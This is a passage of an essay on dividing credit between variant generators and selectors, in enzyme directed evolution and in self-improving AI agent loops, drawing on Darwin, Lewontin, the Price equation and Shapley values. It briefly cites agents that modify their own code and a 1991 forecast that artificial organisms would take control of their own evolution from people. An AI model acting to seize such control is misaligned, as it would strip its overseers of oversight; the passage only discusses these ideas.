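Other systems start with knowledge from nature. A protein language model is trained on large numbers of natural protein sequences and learns which amino acids tend to occur in which contexts. *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents EVOLVEpro, which combines such a model with a second one that learns from laboratory results.

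The team improved six proteins. Mass General Brigham, the hospital network where several team members work, reports that two antibodies bound their targets up to 30 times better and that an enzyme for making RNA became 100 times better at producing accurate copies. The other three proteins, which are used in gene editing, improved twofold to fivefold.

A large gain doesn't show that a sophisticated model produced it, as a dispute in 2026 illustrates. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* method finds 15 to 20 helpful mutations, tests them in pairs and trains a neural network on the 100 to 200 results to predict which larger combinations will work best. One of the resulting enzymes was up to 256 times as active as the natural version (by coincidence, the same figure as in 1993). The institute attributed the network's success to learning how mutations interact.

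Researchers at the DeWitt Lab checked this by fitting a much simpler model to the same data. Their model adds up the effects of individual mutations and cannot represent interactions between them. In *Additivity is all you need?* (2026), they report that its predictions for that enzyme were almost identical to the network's, with a correlation above 0.999. The better enzymes are real, but the simpler model could apparently have contributed everything the network did. Much of the gain also came from one mutation, which raised activity 53-fold by itself, while the others together multiplied that by about five. Arc Institute found this mutation by combining predictions from several models, including a language model, after standard methods had missed it.

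### Laboratories that turn the crank themselves

Robots can now do the physical work too. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025) connected protein models to an automated laboratory at the University of Illinois. A robotic arm moves samples between instruments that mutate the genes, grow the bacteria and measure the enzymes. They say the system removes the need for human intervention, judgement and expertise, and requires only a protein sequence and a way to measure fitness.

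They tried it on two enzymes. One was a phytase, which releases phosphate from plant material in animal feed but works poorly at neutral pH. The other was a methyltransferase, which attaches small carbon groups to molecules. They wanted it to attach ethyl groups instead of the smaller methyl groups. The system tested fewer than 450 variants of each enzyme in four rounds over four weeks. The best phytase was 26 times as active as the natural one at near-neutral pH, and the best methyltransferase was 16 times as active with ethyl groups.

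A protein language model and a statistical model of related natural proteins chose the first 180 variants of each enzyme, and more than half of these outperformed the natural version. The study had no random batch for comparison, but it did compare the model's choices with those a chemist would probably have made. After the second round, a chemist doing traditional directed evolution would take the best methyltransferase with two mutations and add a third. Singh and colleagues built 36 such variants, and 4 of them were clearly better than the best single mutant, compared with 74 of the 90 triple mutants the model chose.

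The model's variants did better in this comparison, but that doesn't show that the model could predict the enzyme's behaviour well. All 36 of the "human" variants shared the same two mutations, so all 36 would do worse if that pair combined badly with other mutations. They illustrate the risk of a dead end that Chen and Arnold described. The model's predictions also matched the measurements only weakly overall, and its 14 suggestions for new single mutations in the second round did poorly. Its predictions were accurate enough to suggest variants worth testing, but not to replace the testing.

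*ProTEUS* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran an experiment on levansucrase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar. In fewer than 100 tests, the agent found variants more than ten times as active as the original. It wrote a rationale for each proposal and rated its own confidence, but people did not use these to change the rankings or the batches. *EnzymeRSI* (2026) presents an enzyme-design system as a case of recursive self-improvement and states that automated laboratories can already complete several rounds of protein evolution without human intervention.

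### The decisions people kept

The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* uses six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, and places current systems between levels 1 and 4. Singh and colleagues place their own system between 3 and 4. A single level may not show which decisions have moved from people to the system, so the table lists the decisions separately for three of the experiments.

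| Decision | Subtilisin, 1993 | Ring-building enzyme, 2025 | Phytase and methyltransferase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which protein to start from | People | People, after testing a range of related proteins | People |
| Which positions may change | People chose a stretch of the gene, chance did the rest | People chose five positions | Models |
| Which variants to make | Chance | Chance for the first batch, then a model | Models |
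| What counts as better | People | People | People |
| What the next round builds on | The colony with the largest halo | A model trained on all results so far | A model trained on all results so far |

Models now do most of the middle of the process, including some of the selection. In the ring-building experiment, the model ranked millions of combinations and selected 90 by prediction, and the laboratory then selected among those by measurement. A breeder has no equivalent of the first step, which would be like examining unhatched eggs and discarding most of them.

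People also made some decisions that don't appear in the table. Singh and colleagues chose their two enzymes partly because both suited fast, automated tests. One input to their models, a score based on evolutionary data, turned out to predict the opposite of what they measured, so they changed the training program to leave it out. This took human judgement, though the finished system runs with very little.

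Only the row about what counts as better stayed the same in all three experiments. Omar Abudayyeh, one of the leaders of the EVOLVEpro project, said of the new tools in Mass General Brigham's announcement, "If we can measure it, we can improve upon it." Somebody still has to decide what to measure, and that decision can change which enzyme scores highest. Yang and colleagues scored each variant by its yield of the desired cis product minus its yield of the trans product. Suppose one enzyme turns 60% of the starting material into cis and 40% into trans, and another turns 30% into cis and none into trans. The first makes twice as much cis, but it scores 20 and the second scores 30. A chemist who could easily separate the two products might prefer the first enzyme and would write a different formula, so the model would learn to propose different variants.

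People who write the test are also responsible for details they didn't mean to include. Testing the phytases took several hours, so Singh and colleagues added chemicals that stop other enzymes from breaking down proteins in the samples. When they later purified the best variants, they found that one of those chemicals was critical to the high activity they had measured. Without anyone picking the mutations, the system had improved the enzyme for a mixture that contained the additive, although the purpose was to help animals digest their feed. Like Arnold, Singh and colleagues concluded that you get what you screen for.

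## The case for crediting the source of the variants

In the enzyme experiments, people always decided what counted as better, but models increasingly proposed variants that were likely to score well. On the view opposed to Darwin's, the source of the variants deserves more of the credit as its proposals improve.

### Gray's stream and Darwin's reply

The Harvard botanist Asa Gray defended Darwin's theory in America but thought it left something out. Nobody in 1860 knew what caused variation, and Gray advised Darwin to assume, until somebody found out, that it had been led along beneficial lines. He compared natural selection to gravity. Streams running down a sloping plain may cut their own channels, but Gray argued that if the channels water the land in a useful pattern that gravity can't explain, we should conclude that someone planned their courses.

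Gray was thinking of God, but his comparison applies to any source of variants. Gravity pulls water through an irrigation ditch, but the farmer whose fields it waters thanks whoever dug the ditch. Selection could likewise act on every variation and still deserve little credit if something had arranged for the right variations to arise.

Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that providentially arranged variations would make "natural selection entirely superfluous" (*To Charles Lyell*, 1 August 1861). He repeated the point on the last pages of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication*, arguing that if every variation were planned from the beginning, there would be no need for so many harmful ones, or for so many more young than can survive.

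Darwin therefore accepted Gray's conditional, that selection matters little if variation is directed, but denied that variation is directed. In *To Asa Gray*, a letter he had sent two months earlier, he explained that his main objection was the "enormous field of undesigned variability" he had found in domestic animals, not that designed variation would make selection superfluous. Many of these animals' variations are useless to people and harmful to the animals. Darwin asked whether God had made dogs vary so that people could breed one with jaws fitted to pin down a bull. He argued that anyone who thinks not has no reason to think that God planned the similar variations behind a woodpecker's tail.

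In a second letter to Lyell that August, Darwin imagined a dozen slight variations, of which one survives and eleven perish. He thought it "mere verbiage" to say that God had ordained all twelve. Someone who could arrange variations and wanted only one would not need the other eleven.

Darwin's example suggests looking at how many of a generator's proposals fail. Selection is superfluous only if every proposal succeeds, but failures don't prove that a generator is blind, since a good mechanic may try three repairs before one works. Darwin had no reason to discuss generators in between, which are right more often than chance but still often wrong. Biologists have since agreed with him, against Gray, that mutations do not arise because they would help. But people build some AI generators to favour changes that would help, so Darwin's reason for crediting the selector does not automatically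 apply to them.

### Whether selection creates or only sorts

Lyell made a related complaint in his journal in March 1860. He compared natural selection to the Hindu gods Vishnu, who preserves, and Siva, who destroys, and wrote that Darwin had left out Brahma, who creates. Beatty (2016), in *The Creativity of Natural Selection?*, traces the long argument that followed. He finds that Darwin's supporters called selection creative on two grounds: that it starts evolutionary change, and that it is partly responsible for the variation it acts on.

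Darwin illustrated the first ground with wolves. In one example, a pack already contains slim, fast wolves and heavier, slower ones. Evolution starts only when selection changes, as deer become scarce and the fast wolves do better. In another example, evolution starts when a wolf is born with a new taste in prey. Darwin dropped the second example from the fifth edition of the *Origin*, after the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that interbreeding would dilute any single new variation.

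The biologist August Weismann defended the second ground using the example of Japanese cocks with six-foot tail feathers. As with the pigeons, each choice of parents had made slightly longer feathers possible, and no such bird had suddenly hatched among ordinary fowl.

Early geneticists such as Hugo de Vries and Thomas Hunt Morgan objected that this can't go on indefinitely. When breeders select for a trait, progress eventually slows and stops because the animals have come to share the same useful genes, and it resumes only after a new mutation. De Vries compared selection to a sieve, which needs someone to keep filling it, and Morgan called the origin of new types "the real creative steps". Theodosius Dobzhansky, a later geneticist, replied that selection is much more than a sieve. *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection* quotes a remark by Julian Huxley, who thought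 that mutation and selection were creative only together.

Both grounds support giving the selector of AI agents some credit. When people replace a benchmark, a mediocre agent may become the best in the archive, much as the fast wolves did when deer grew scarce. Choosing a parent also affects which agents come next, since each child starts from its parent's code. But a language model can add a technique that no agent in the archive has ever used, because the technique was in its training data. Weismann's breeders had to move the range of variation one generation at a time, while a language model can use this outside knowledge to skip many of those steps. The selector can't take credit for the skipped steps.

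### How a biased supply changes the outcome

Even blind variation can influence where evolution goes if some variants arise more often than others. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, imagines a blind robot climbing a mountain. It reaches for a hold, and the higher the hold, the more likely it is to pull itself up. If its left limbs are longer or more active, it finds more holds on the left, so it climbs up and to the left.

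For genes, Stoltzfus considers a population that can take either of two beneficial mutations, A or B. When new mutations are rare, the odds that A rather than B spreads first are approximately:

odds of A over B = (mutation rate to A ÷ mutation rate to B) × (benefit of A ÷ benefit of B)

If mutation A arises 16 times as often as mutation B but gives half the benefit, the odds are 16 × ½, or 8 to 1, in favour of A, the worse mutation. Doubling how often a mutation arises has exactly the same effect on the odds as doubling its benefit. The odds did not change when Stoltzfus strengthened selection in simulations by making both benefits up to 200 times larger.

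The result depends on mutations arriving one at a time. Stoltzfus compares this to a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, where a customer accepts or refuses each dish as it passes. If five salmon dishes pass for each tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon. At a buffet, the same customer would take the tuna. In the simulations, mutation bias had almost no effect when both variants were already present in as little as 0.5% of the population.

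Real organisms show the effect too. Stoltzfus cites an experiment in which a virus evolved in the presence of a mutation-causing chemical. Mutations that cut a protein short evolved eleven times, and all eleven were the type the chemical favours. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes bacteria that Deepa Agashe and colleagues engineered to make different kinds of copying error. Strains that made more of the usually rare errors had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the normal bias had access to up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations.

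*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports a similar pattern in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed to demonstrate the power of selection. Random changes to a biomorph's "genes" produce some shapes, especially simple ones, many orders of magnitude more often than others. In simulations, a moderately fit shape that arises often can beat a fitter one that rarely arises.

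In a self-improvement loop that generates many candidates and compares them, the selector can choose only from what the generator produces. Suppose one proposed change in ten would raise an agent's score by two points and one in a thousand would raise it by four. A batch of 64 almost certainly includes a two-point change, but only about 6% of batches include a four-point change. In the other 94%, even a perfect selector can do no better than a two-point change.

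This gives the generator causal credit, because a different supply of variants would have led to a different result. It isn't yet much of a case for authorship credit. The robot's bias to the left doesn't depend on the left being higher, and the chemical's bias towards certain mutations doesn't depend on whether they help the virus.

### Measuring how directed variation is

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought, like evolution, works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them and keeps the ones that do. In Campbell's sense, blind variation need not be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a strict order, but the sweep is blind because the order does not depend on where the other ships are.

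Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, later turned blindness into a matter of degree by defining its opposite, sightedness. For a single idea:

sightedness = p × u × v

Here p is the probability that the person produces the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the person already knew it would be useful. Each runs from 0 to 1. An electrician who recognises a blown fuse and replaces it scores close to 1. Someone who opens a four-digit lock with a lucky first guess scores 0, because v is 0.

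The third factor, v, distinguishes a directed generator from one whose bias happens to help. Somebody who thumps every broken radio will sometimes fix one with a loose wire. The thump was certain and it worked, so p and u are both 1, but v is 0 because the person would have thumped the radio whatever its fault. A mutation bias that happens to favour useful changes is blind for the same reason.

For a language model, v is hard to determine because nobody can directly observe how far the model "knew" that an edit would help. Researchers can more easily compare the share of its proposals that help with the share of random changes that do, as in the ring-building enzyme experiment. This ratio can show that the supply of variants is better than random, but not whether the generator responds to the problem or merely has tendencies that suit it.

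One way to test whether variation is directed is to change the problem and see whether the proposals change with it. Adding manganese causes the same copying errors in a gene whether the chemist wants an enzyme that tolerates solvents or one that tolerates heat. Suppose a language model proposes one kind of edit after reading about programs that crashed and another after reading about programs that ran too slowly. If each kind helps more with the problem that prompted it, the variation is directed in the sense that matters for credit.

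### Language models that write the changes

Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) that a language model could replace random mutation in evolving programs. They trained a model on programmers' edits to real code and the programmers' descriptions of those edits. Then they put one to five bugs into a short program and counted how often a single change fixed it. The success rate of random changes fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five. The model's success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug.

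Fixing one of several bugs may not improve a program until the others are fixed too, just as some mutations help only in combination. The language model in "Evolution through Large Models" could make several related changes at once. The paper also describes using it to evolve hundreds of thousands of working programs that build simulated walking robots, starting from a few programs written by hand.

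Later systems use the same arrangement. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) names FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which improve programs for mathematical and engineering problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², in which agents modify their own code. A current loop can give its generator much more information than Lehman's team did, including records of what the parent tried and where it failed.

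Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin anticipated this in 1991. According to Lo and Zhao's summary of their essay, Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to take over control of their own evolution from people. Evolution would then be far faster than in biology, because organisms would directly pass on what they had learned and innovation would come from design instead of random variation. Sedgwick saw design in the breeder's choice of which animals to mate, whereas Farmer and Belin expected it in the production of the variants.

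Lo and Zhao express the forecast mathematically. In their Darwinian model, individuals can't learn, so a population adapts only as those who already behave in the best way become more common. If such individuals are rare at first, this can take arbitrarily long. In a second version, individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, so the population no longer depends on those rare individuals. In a third, each agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

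In this third version, testing more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants, so going from 8 variants to 64 adds about as much as going from 64 to 512. When testing uses resources, the best number of variants falls as the agents become better learners. This supports crediting the generator, since selection adds less when the source of improvements is better. However, the result comes from a simplified model in which the agents both generate the variants and choose among them.

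Mathematics offers perhaps the best example of a selector with little claim to the result. Lo and Zhao describe how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In about 88 hours, the agents found a proof that a smoothly forced flow can break down in finite time. They spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that Lean, a proof checker, could verify. Lean is an almost ideal selector because it accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, but nobody would call it the author of the proof. The mathematicians who posed the problem and specified what would count as a solution deserve credit for the question, but they didn't prove the theorem either.

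Someone who credits the selector could reply that people had already stated this problem precisely. In Arnold's silicon experiment, by contrast, deciding what to look for was a large part of the discovery. The case for crediting the generator is strongest when the criterion was already public and the hard part was meeting it.

### How much information choosing can supply

Information theory offers a way to compare the two contributions. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one variant out of 64 conveys at most 6 bits, because six such questions are enough to single out one of 64 things (2⁶ = 64). Over 80 rounds the choices convey at most:

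80 × 6 = 480 bits = 60 bytes

Counted in bytes, the selector's contribution was 60, enough for about 60 letters of plain English. If each of the 80 edits that the loop kept was 2,000 characters long, the generator's contribution was 160,000 bytes, more than 2,600 times as much.

The comparison gives the generator too much credit, because a program that types random characters can also produce 160,000 bytes without any knowledge of what would help. A fairer measure is how much less selection is needed because the generator is directed.

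Random typing with a 64-character alphabet would produce a particular 20-character edit once in 64²⁰, or 2¹²⁰, attempts, so finding it by selection alone takes 120 bits of information. If a language model proposes that edit once in 64 attempts, selection supplies only 6 of those bits and the model supplies the other 114. The real gap is smaller because many different edits might do the same job, but the model would usually still supply most of the bits.

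By the same method, the breeder deserves more of the credit when variation is blind. In the invented fantail example, the fancier kept one chick in a hundred at each of eight steps, which comes to about 53 bits of information. The mutations supplied none of the information about which tail the fancier wanted. Darwin and Gray can therefore both be right about their own cases, because the division of credit depends on how directed the variation is.

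In many AI loops, the generator also receives information directly from the test results. The limit of 6 bits applies only to the decision about which variant to keep. If the generator also reads which of 100 problems each variant solved, it can receive up to 100 bits per variant. With 64 variants in each of 80 rounds, that is up to 512,000 bits, or 64,000 bytes. The true figure would be much lower, because related agents tend to pass and fail the same problems. Even so, the people who wrote the problems may have contributed far more than 60 bytes, because the results can inform the proposals as well as rank them.

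The most direct reply to the argument is that the selector's few bits may be the ones that matter. A doctor who chooses between two drugs conveys one bit, while the instructions for making either drug would fill many pages. If one drug would cure the patient and the other kill them, the patient's life depends on that one bit. Similarly, a model may write 64 plausible edits, only one of which improves the agent. Nearly all the text came from the model, but a loop that kept an edit at random would usually keep one that didn't help.

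This reply shows that a choice can deserve a lot of causal credit even if it supplies little information, but not that the selector's bits always matter more. The doctor's choice saves nobody if neither drug works, and getting one good edit into a batch of 64 may be harder than picking it out. The number of bits limits how much of an edit's content can come from choosing among finished proposals, but it doesn't measure how valuable that content is.

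### Who trained the generator

People who favour crediting the selector can also argue that a language model gets its skill by learning from text and code that people wrote. The company that makes the model usually trains it further on people's judgements of its answers and decides which version to release. If credit moves from the selector to the generator because the generator directed the variation, it may have to move again, to the people who made the generator able to do so. Lehman's model, for example, was good at repairing programs because it had learned from a large collection of programmers' repairs.

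*The Metaphor of the Architect in Darwin* (Noguera-Solano, 2013) quotes a letter to Lyell from June 1860 in which Darwin considered a similar regress. An architect exists only because more general laws produced human beings. But Darwin wrote that nobody who credits an architect with a building thinks it necessary to mention those laws, so the architect can still be credited despite having causes of their own.

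A pigeon fancier who learned to judge birds from an older fancier still deserves credit for breeding them, and the teacher deserves credit for the teaching. If having learned from others disqualified a generator from credit, it would also disqualify the breeder and the engineer who wrote the benchmark. The fact that a generator learned from others therefore isn't enough by itself to return credit to the selector.

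Whether a language model can answer for its choices matters more for authorship credit than for causal credit. Credit can stop with a breeder because a breeder, like a shepherd and unlike a hawk, can answer for a choice. If a language model can't do that, authorship credit for its edits must go to people or to nobody. A model can write a rationale for an edit, as the agent in the levansucrase experiment did for its proposals, but the rationale doesn't necessarily describe what produced the edit.

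If authorship credit does pass back, most recipients get very little of it. The programmers whose work trained the model resemble Darwin's pear growers, who each made a tiny part of an enormous collective contribution. A programmer has a much stronger claim if the model reproduces their published repair almost line for line.

The people who trained the model are easier to identify, and they did intend it to write useful code. They can claim credit for making a good generator, but their claim to a particular edit is weaker, much as the chemists who learned to make gene copying less accurate can't claim every enzyme that other laboratories found with their method. The developers' claim is still stronger than the chemists', because the chemists supplied only random errors, while the developers worked to make the model's proposals likely to succeed.

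## The case against dividing credit into shares

Some biologists and philosophers think there is usually no fact about how much of a result is due to each of its causes. If they are right, no evidence could settle how to divide credit between the selector and the generator, for example by giving 60% to the people who wrote the test and 40% to the language model that wrote the edits.

### Bricks and mortar

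Richard Lewontin made this argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, every part of the wall depends on both people, and Lewontin thought it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

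When two people both lay bricks, the causes add, because each person's bricks make the same difference to the wall however many the other lays. But the effect of mortar depends on the bricks, and the effect of bricks depends on the mortar. Lewontin concluded that we can assign amounts to the causes of a single event only if they act independently, so he thought it made no sense to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

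The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), gives an example from physics where the question does make sense. We can ask whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration. One law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 6 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 3 in the same direction, then gravity accounts for two thirds of the acceleration.

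Credit for some improvements to AI agents can be divided into shares. If one engineer fixes a bug that made an agent fail six benchmark problems, and another fixes an unrelated bug that made it fail three others, their shares of the gain are clear. Credit for a generator and a selector doesn't divide this way, because the value of the selector's choices depends on what the generator produces.

Measuring contributions in bits gives amounts that add up, as in the example of the 20-character edit. But those amounts are shares of the search for the edit, not of the improvement it makes.

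### Dividing differences instead

Biologists who accept that they can't divide one plant's height between genes and environment often divide the differences among many plants instead. They use analysis of variance, a statistical technique, to estimate how much of the variation is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with another one, whose answer depends on which plants are in the sample.

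The same problem would arise in a survey of self-improvement loops. Suppose that a loop's gain, in benchmark points, depends on its generator and its selection rule as follows:

| | Lenient selection | Strict selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 1 | 3 |
| Strong generator | 5 | 15 |

The shares depend on the mixture of laboratories being compared, even when the table stays the same. Generators account for 100% of the differences in gain if every laboratory selects strictly and only the generators differ, while selection accounts for 100% if every laboratory has the strong generator and they differ only in how they select.

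Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. With equal numbers of all four kinds of loop, the variance of the gains (their average squared distance from the mean) is 29. If every laboratory switched to strict selection, the variance would rise to 36, even though the laboratories would no longer differ in how they select. So the part of the variance attributed to selection isn't the amount that would disappear if every laboratory selected in the same way.

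People use such figures to decide what is worth changing. Lewontin criticised the idea that a highly heritable trait must be hard to alter, arguing that if this were true, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism. Similarly, even if a survey found that generators explained all the differences, writing a better test might still help.

Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the results that each genotype gives in each environment. In one of his examples, fruit-fly larvae of different genotypes grew at three temperatures, and the genotypes that survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes wide agreement that we can't single out genes or environment for credit in an individual case. Northcott also argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure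 of the strength of causes in whole populations.

Lewontin acknowledged an exception. If strict selection added the same number of points whichever generator a loop had, the effects of selection and the generator would add together, and the mixture of laboratories wouldn't matter. He thought researchers often assumed this without good evidence.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published an exact way to split a change between two generations into a part that evolutionary biologists call selection and a part that covers everything else. It seems to be what someone would need to divide credit between a selector and a generator.

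Let *z* be an agent's score, *w* the number of children it has, and Δ*z* the average difference between its children's scores and its own. A bar over a letter means the average over all the parents, and so does E. An agent contributes *w* children with an average score of *z* + Δ*z*, so the average score of all the children is:

E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Subtracting the parents' average score, z̄, gives the change from one generation to the next:

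Δz̄ = [E(wz)/w̄ − z̄] + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance of *w* and *z* measures how far agents with higher scores tend to have more children. Its definition is Cov(w,z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄, so the part in square brackets equals Cov(w,z)/w̄. This gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The change in the average equals a selection term plus the average change from parent to child, weighted by each parent's number of children.

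Suppose four agents score 20, 30, 40 and 50, an average of 35. The loop drops the bottom two and gives two children to each of the top two, so the average number of children is 1. The average of each agent's number of children (*w*) times its score (*z*) is (0 + 0 + 80 + 100) ÷ 4 = 45, so the selection term is 45 − 35 = +10. If the language model's edits lower the children's scores by 4 points on average, the total change is 10 − 4 = +6. If the edits raise them by 5 points on average, the total change is 10 + 5 = +15.

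The second term includes more than the edits. The biologist Steven Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that it covers every cause of change outside the selection term. If somebody made the benchmark harder between the two generations, the second term would also include the resulting fall in scores.

Frank himself called the Price equation a "mathematical tautology", and critics have used the phrase against it. They compare the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that rewriting the same quantity in a new form can reveal relations that were hard to see. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, similarly values the equation more as a general theory of selection than as a way of predicting change. Neither defence depends on treating the equation's two terms as shares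 of credit.

### Why the two terms are not shares of credit

Dividing credit into shares can give selection more than 100% of the credit. If the edits add 5 points on average and selection adds 10, selection's share is 10 of the 15 points, or two thirds. If the edits average −4 points and selection still adds 10, the total gain is 6 points and selection's share is 167%. A share above 100% is odd, but it might be acceptable if the 10 points were really due to the selector.

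The selection term depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose the four agents had scored 32, 34, 36 and 38. Their average would still be 35, but keeping the top two would raise it by only 2 points. If all four had scored 35, even the strictest selection rule would add nothing.

In a self-improvement loop, the differences that selection acts on come from earlier edits. Suppose a loop starts with four copies of an agent that scores 35, and the language model's edits change their scores by −15, −5, +5 and +15. The average change is 0, so the second term is 0. The copies now score 20, 30, 40 and 50. In the next round, the loop keeps the top two and copies them without changes, which raises the average by 10. Over the two rounds, the selection terms add up to +10 and the second terms add up to 0, even though there would have been no gain without the edits.

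The split also depends on where a generation begins, even if the loop itself stays the same. Suppose an agent scores 40 and the model proposes four edited versions of it, which score 34, 38, 42 and 46. The loop keeps the best and deletes the rest. If every tested version counts as a child, the edits contribute 0 on average and selection contributes 6. If only versions that enter the archive count, the agent has one child, and its entire 6-point gain is credited to the edits.

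Biologists face the same choice. Some genes get into more than half of a parent's sperm or eggs. This is a kind of selection within the parent, but it becomes part of the second term if biologists count from parents to offspring. Wolf and Wade, in *On the assignment of fitness to parents and offspring*, discuss a long-running dispute over whether some of an offspring's fitness should count as its parent's. Frank explains that one can apply the equation again inside its own second term, which biologists do to separate selection within groups from selection between them. An engineer could do the same to recover the selection among the four edited versions. But the model may also have considered and rejected several drafts before it proposed each version, and the equation gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another.

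Another difficulty is that the equation has more than one form. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), work out how much difference each cause makes by considering what would have happened without it. To do this for the loop, we need to know what edits to the two dropped agents would have achieved. Suppose the edits add 5 points to the children of the top two agents but would have added only 1 point to the children of the dropped two.

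The actual change was +15. Without selection, each agent would have had one child, and the average edit would have added 3 points, so selection made a difference of 12. Without the edits, the change would have been +10, so the edits made a difference of 5. The two differences sum to 17, which is more than the total change of 15. Two of the points depended on selecting the agents that responded best to editing, so those two points count towards both differences.

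The standard form of the equation assigns these two points to the edits, giving selection 10 points and the edits 5. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another form, which assigns them to selection, giving selection 12 and the edits 3. Selection's apparent share is therefore 67% or 80%, depending on the form used, for the same agents, edits and scores.

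Biologists usually can't observe what offspring a childless animal would have had, so they have to adopt a convention. Price assumed that such offspring would not have differed from their parents, which Okasha and Otsuka consider biologically implausible. An engineer could find out how the offspring of dropped agents would have differed by editing copies of those agents and testing them. This would measure the overlap, but it wouldn't determine who should get credit for it.

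Philosophers also disagree about the method. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) rejects Okasha and Otsuka's what-if comparison and prefers partial derivatives, which measure how quickly the result would change if one quantity changed slightly. These rates would help an engineer decide what to improve next, but they needn't add up to the total gain either.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, makes the best case for splits of this kind. He agrees that they are pure algebra until someone chooses what to hold fixed, but he thinks isolating one cause can still be useful, because we can rarely calculate the effects of changing everything at once. He compares the Price equation with a method economists use to study wage gaps. Suppose one group has 10 years of schooling and earns £2 an hour for each year, while another has 12 years and earns £3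 an hour for each. The gap is £16 an hour. The two extra years explain £4 of it at the first group's rate, but £6 at the second group's. Both figures are valid answers to clear questions, but neither is the only correct share for schooling.

The Price equation may also track the wrong quantity for an AI loop. Bassett, Potter and De Jong note in *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* that people who run evolutionary algorithms usually care about the best individual, not the average. Suppose two agents scoring 40 and 50 have two children each, and the four children score 30, 34, 40 and 60. The edits changed scores by −4 on average, but they also produced the first agent to score 60, and a company would probably release that agent and ignore the rest.

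### Averaging over every order

People still have practical reasons to divide responsibility. For example, *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide it between two risk factors after something has gone wrong. The best reply to Lewontin is a general rule for dividing what a group achieves together, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

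The rule adds the contributors one at a time and records how much the result improves when each one joins. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each contributor's improvements. Suppose a loop gains 12 points with both a language model and a test. With only the model, it keeps edits at random and gains 2 points. With only the test, it has no edits to keep and gains nothing.

| Order | Generator adds | Selector adds |
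|---|---|---|
| Generator joins first | 2 | 10 |
| Selector joins first | 12 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 7 | 5 |

The generator therefore gets 58% of the credit and the selector 42%. The rule accounts for interaction because each contributor is counted as joining both early and late. Shapley also proved that no other rule meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and one that never makes a difference must get nothing. If two results are added together, each contributor's share of the combined result must equal the sum of its shares of the two.

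Software suits this method because engineers can test every combination. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Ming Liu tested all 32 (2⁵) combinations of five parts of an AI agent's harness: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection (a prompt for the agent to evaluate its own work). Liu used a small language model and tested it on questions that require combining several facts and on school mathematics problems.

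The Shapley values changed with the task. Reflection contributed about 2% of the full agent's gain on the factual questions and 27% on the mathematics. Planning had a negative value on both, so the other parts' shares added up to more than 100%. The effect of reflection also depended on the model's size. On the factual questions, adding it to an agent with only tools lowered the small model's score and raised a larger model's score by the same amount.

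Another of Liu's results supports dividing credit into shares. On the factual questions, a formula that gave each part a fixed effect and ignored interactions explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, so interactions there were small compared with the parts' separate effects. Lewontin's objection still applies to other tasks and models, as the results for reflection illustrate. Much of the formula's good fit may come from one part, since agents with tools scored nearly five times as high on average as agents without them.

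Shapley values can also help engineers compare components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses them to assess how well different language models plan, reason and act within an agent. Models with higher values tended to get better ratings from another language model, with correlations of 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. These correlations support using Shapley values to choose a model for each job, but they don't show that the values are the right way to divide credit for the agent's success.

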